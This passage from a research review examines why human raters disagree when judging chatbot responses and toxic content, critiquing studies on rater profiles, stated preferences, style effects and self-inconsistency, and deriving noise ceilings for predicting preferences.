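1. They draw 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. The decoder predicts the ratings of every item under each candidate profile.
3. For each rater, they calculate how well each candidate predicts that rater's examples.
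4. They search for the set of two, four or eight profiles that predicts best when every rater gets the best-fitting one. The search replaces one profile at a time and stops when no replacement helps.
5. A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best predicts their own examples, and a decoder trained on the clusters predicts their other ratings.

Two raters can be in the same cluster without having rated any of the same items, because the decoder can produce a judgment for any item under any profile. The table compares the clusters with the covariate that had the largest gain in each dataset, again in nats.

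| Dataset | Best grouping by one covariate | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionQA | Ideology: 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Importance of religion: 0.010 | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| DICES-990 | Country: 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

Four clusters explained more of the disagreement than the best covariate in all three datasets. In OpinionQA, the two-cluster solution largely matched ideology, with one cluster consisting almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. In DICES, the four clusters cut across every demographic group almost evenly.

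These clusters look like latent types, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and OpinionQA may follow one of very few patterns. The DICES figures also fit a single continuous scale with no types. Two, four and eight clusters kept 60%, 88% and 93% of the information in the examples. If raters differed along one normally distributed scale, the best division into two, four or eight bands would keep 64%, 88% and 97% of the variance. The match is only suggestive, because information measured in nats isn't the same as variance. But the two-cluster profiles also fit a single scale, since they mainly contrast raters who tolerate offensive language with raters who are sensitive to it.

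That contrast is mostly leniency, which cancels in comparisons, so the clusters may say little about which of two answers a rater prefers.

### A profile is a summary of behaviour

One DICES profile begins "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior". The encoder generated it from one person's ratings of offensive conversations, so it describes those ratings fairly but can't explain them. The encoder was instructed to give general beliefs that could apply in other situations, but some profiles instead list rating habits, such as "Inconsistency in applying standards" and a focus on the last turn of the conversation.

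The profile decoder is given information about how a person has already answered the same kind of question, while the demographic decoder is given only self-reported demographics. The better performance of profiles therefore doesn't show that values explain more than demographics. Clusters have the same advantage as profiles because new raters are assigned to them based on past ratings. With eight clusters, choosing a description from a fixed list worked slightly better than writing each rater an individual profile in both DICES and OpinionQA, probably because the algorithm checks each description against the rater's examples and the encoder doesn't.

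Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the decoder responds sensibly to the wording of a profile by giving Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asking it to match them. Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance. This shows that the decoder interprets profiles roughly as a person would, but not that the raters hold those values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values could explain the same ratings. Their list of future work includes asking people whether their profiles describe them.

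The profile comes from some of a rater's ratings and is tested on others, so the predictions aren't circular. They show that raters differ in stable ways that recorded covariates miss (unobserved heterogeneity). The 14% to 16% that the examples remove probably underestimates these differences, since a few examples can't reveal everything about a rater. A harder test would be to write a profile from someone's toxicity ratings and use it to predict which chatbot answers they prefer. If that worked, it would be much easier to defend calling it a profile of values.

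### Values that people state for themselves

To learn whether values explain disagreement, researchers need to measure them separately from the ratings. There is less evidence of this kind, and it is weaker. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 basic values a social-media post expressed. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post, in regressions that also included age and partisanship. At the usual significance threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 19, so some of these links are probably real. But statistical significance doesn't measure how much of the disagreement they account for. The concern for care that survived in D3CODE was also measured separately from the ratings.

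PRISM includes a comparison closer to chatbot preferences. Before the conversations, participants scored how important it was to them that a chatbot be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they scored their favourite model on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that the two later sets of scores mostly correlated strongly with each other, but only weakly with the scores from before the conversations.

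The study's design could explain these correlations even if people do know what they want. Nearly everyone said that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, and a preference that everybody shares can't predict differences between people. Priorities also depend on the conversation, since someone who cares a lot about facts may still ask for a poem. Kirk and colleagues mention the conversation, the model and the task design as possible confounders. The later scores also concern only the model that each participant had already rated highest, so the correlations don't test whether stated preferences predict which answer a person picks.

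Sorensen and colleagues' experiments come closer to such a test. The decoder had to predict which of a PRISM participant's top two answers was the favourite. Stated preferences improved its predictions by 0.004 nats, the same as age, and participants' own written instructions for an ideal chatbot improved them by 0.011. But a variable that appears to record only the order in which the survey displayed the preference questions improved them by 0.013. Display order can't plausibly affect which answer somebody likes, so gains of this size are probably noise. PRISM therefore can't yet show whether what people say they want predicts their choices any better than their age does.

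## Disagreement from ambiguous items, unclear tasks and inconsistent raters

On toxicity and safety ratings, even examples of a rater's own past judgments removed only 14% to 16% of the uncertainty about that rater's other ratings. Some of the remaining uncertainty probably reflects tastes that a few examples can't reveal. But some may not reflect lasting differences between people, because raters also misread unclear requests, miss errors and change their minds.

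### What divided raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters per pair. They count a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. They developed ten categories of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset.

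| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying vs refusing | 5% | 4% |
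| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement on a pair can have several causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that factors such as style and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. If that figure covers only these two classes, style must influence at least 53%, since underspecified prompts account for at most 22%.

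They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. When three of them independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). They also sampled only pairs on which raters disagreed. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, so even if raters had chosen at random, many of their disagreements would look like disagreements about length. Coding some pairs on which raters agreed would show how much more often length differs when raters disagree.

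### Whether a taste for style is stable

Even if style causes most of these disagreements, a preference for one style may be a stable difference between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe style as a matter of individual taste, so the disagreements in the style categories could come from unobserved differences between raters.

Underspecified prompts and errors are more likely to cause disagreement that doesn't last. Together they affect at most 34% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2. Some of this disagreement could also be stable, if one rater always takes requests literally or another always checks the facts.

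MultiPref could help settle the question, because its 189 raters judged an average of 225 pairs each. With that many judgments, the share of pairs in which a rater picks the longer response has a standard error of about three percentage points. If raters who favour long responses in one half of their pairs also favour them in the other half, their preference for length is stable.

Some evidence suggests that people's stated wishes last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own descriptions of how a chatbot should behave. 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. It's easy to agree with something you wrote yourself, though 47% did make changes, mostly small ones. People whose wishes are stable may still choose inconsistently, and stated preferences predicted choices poorly in the original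 PRISM data.

### The same responses in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends mainly on the item, the rater or the task format. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's preference data, each with two possible responses, and recruited 33 computer-science students as raters. Two students judged each conversation, each in two sessions. In one session they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better one or declared a tie. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

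A student's two scores also imply a choice between the responses, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could compare the formats directly. The weighted kappa in the table measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
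| One student, scoring and choosing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

(In the remaining cases, one of the two verdicts was a tie.)

The students agreed with themselves only slightly more than they agreed with each other. If we treat the kappas as correlations, which is roughly right, about 40% of the variance in choices comes from a shared view of which response is better, another 10% from stable individual tastes that hold across both formats, and the other 50% from changes in occasion or format. Stable taste would then account for only about a sixth of the disagreement.

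That estimate probably understates the role of taste. The fairest comparison would be between one student's scores and another student's choices, which Dsouza and Kovatchev don't report, and agreement there is likely lower than 0.40. The estimate also comes from a small group of students who were given vague instructions. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement over chatbot responses doesn't come from lasting differences between people.

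Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items with large disagreements were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and an item's level of disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its level in the other. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous whatever the format.

This doesn't follow, because the difference between two people's answers is a very rough measure of an item's ambiguity. Suppose each item has the same spread of opinion in both formats, and that spread varies widely between items, with a standard deviation half its mean. With two independent judgments per item in each format, the correlation between formats would still be only about 0.26. Differences in leniency lower it further, because two students who both prefer the first response can give it very different scores.

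Whether raters read or hear the responses may also change which one they prefer. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had new raters judge 100 pairs of PRISM responses, with about nine people reading each pair and another nine listening to it. The readers and the listeners gave the higher average score to the same response in only 53 pairs. Many of these responses may have been so close in quality that a second group of readers would have reversed the result too, but the study had no such group. Among readers, differences between the responses accounted for only 24% of the variance in individual scores. In a statistical model, however, the effect of listening varied between prompts by more than chance would predict.

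### Identical responses with different scores

The most direct evidence of inconsistency is one person giving different scores to the same response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for such cases and found 44 in which the rater, prompt, response and model were the same but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

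We can't use these cases to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They started with 136 such pairs with similar prompts. Requiring identical prompts left 135, then requiring identical responses left 65, and then requiring the same model left 44. To calculate a rate, we'd also need the number of identical pairs whose ratings differed by less than 15 points, which they don't report.

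The paper gives two totals for pairs with similar prompts, but both include pairs whose responses differ, so neither is the missing number of identical pairs. One table lists 683 pairs, of which 19.9% have large gaps. Another lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% have large gaps. The larger total probably includes pairs of different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM's 8,011 opening messages, with up to four answers each, would produce up to 48,066 such pairs. People are supposed to score different answers differently. Even if 683 is the right total, the share of identical pairs with large gaps could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. PRISM is public, so a researcher could count the identical pairs.

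Some of the 44 cases may not be contradictions over time. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the opening message in PRISM, participants saw two responses from the same model. A model can produce the same text twice, so some participants may have scored two copies side by side. A reply can also deserve different scores in different conversations. Of the 44 cases, 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, about which few people have firm views.

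Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no real preference. They attribute another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers assigned these labels by judging the content, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of inconsistency can look the same in the data.

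A rate can be calculated from a second dataset, PluriHarms, though for reworded prompts instead of identical ones. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words.

| Request | Average difference between wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 0.0 | 5.0% |
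| Reverse-engineering an app | 1.1 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 14.9 | 24.2% |

The app's average scores barely differed, so the large individual gaps mostly cancelled out, which looks like inconsistency. The reactor wordings had different averages, so part of that variation came from many raters reacting to the wording in the same way.

Rater characteristics did not predict inconsistency in PluriHarms, but Ghafouri and colleagues used a questionable measure of inconsistency for this test. They counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme such as privacy, even though a rater could have good reasons to consider one privacy request harmless and another dangerous.

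### How self-contradiction limits prediction

PRISM-X also measures participants' self-consistency when choosing between chatbots. In each trial, participants talked to four models, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Kirk, Liu and colleagues turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the explicit one. The two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the average for random rankings. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put a given pair of models in the same order about 79% of the time.

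Participants ranked and rated the same conversations in the same trial, so the comparison doesn't measure consistency over time. They would probably be less consistent over a few weeks. But some of the mismatch may come from the difference between ranking and rating, and people might be more consistent if they repeated the same task.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues use the 68.8% as a ceiling for language models that simulate participants. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the four conversations, and it picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. But the true noise ceiling is higher than 68.8%, because a mistake in either of a person's two answers can make them disagree, while a perfect prediction is compared with only one answer that could be a mistake.

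Suppose a rater has a real preference between two responses, and each recorded choice matches it with probability p. If errors are independent, two choices agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a rater who repeats a choice 80% of the time:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.1 = 0, and the solution above one half is

p = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89

A predictor given the rater's real preference would therefore be right about 89% of the time, and no predictor could do better. For the 79% in PRISM-X, the same calculation gives about 88%.

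The 89% ceiling assumes that every choice is equally prone to error. If raters were certain about 60% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 40%, they would also repeat 80% of their choices, but the best predictor would be right only 80% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs with the same repeat rate give ceilings between 80% and 89%. Raters can also look more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier answers, in which case the true ceiling is lower than the calculated one.

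| Raters repeat their choice | Ceiling, equal errors | Ceiling, certainty or coin flips | Stable share of variance on an evenly split pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 72% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Noise alone can therefore produce a lot of disagreement. Two raters with identical preferences who each repeat 79% of their choices would still disagree with each other 21% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues cite 63% agreement between raters judging helpful and harmless responses, so those raters disagreed 37% of the time. If they were as consistent as the raters in PRISM-X, which is only a guess, noise could account for more than half of their disagreement.

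The last column of the table applies this to demographics. Suppose a pair divides raters evenly and age explains 4% of the variance in their choices, as in the necklace example. If raters repeat 80% of their choices, 40% of the variance is noise and 60% is stable. Age then explains 6.7% of the stable variance, and stable differences that age doesn't capture account for another 56% of the total. If raters repeat only 60% of their choices, age explains 20% of the stable variance, and other stable differences account for only 16% of the total. None of these studies had people make the same choice between chatbot responses twice, in the same format and after a delay, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.
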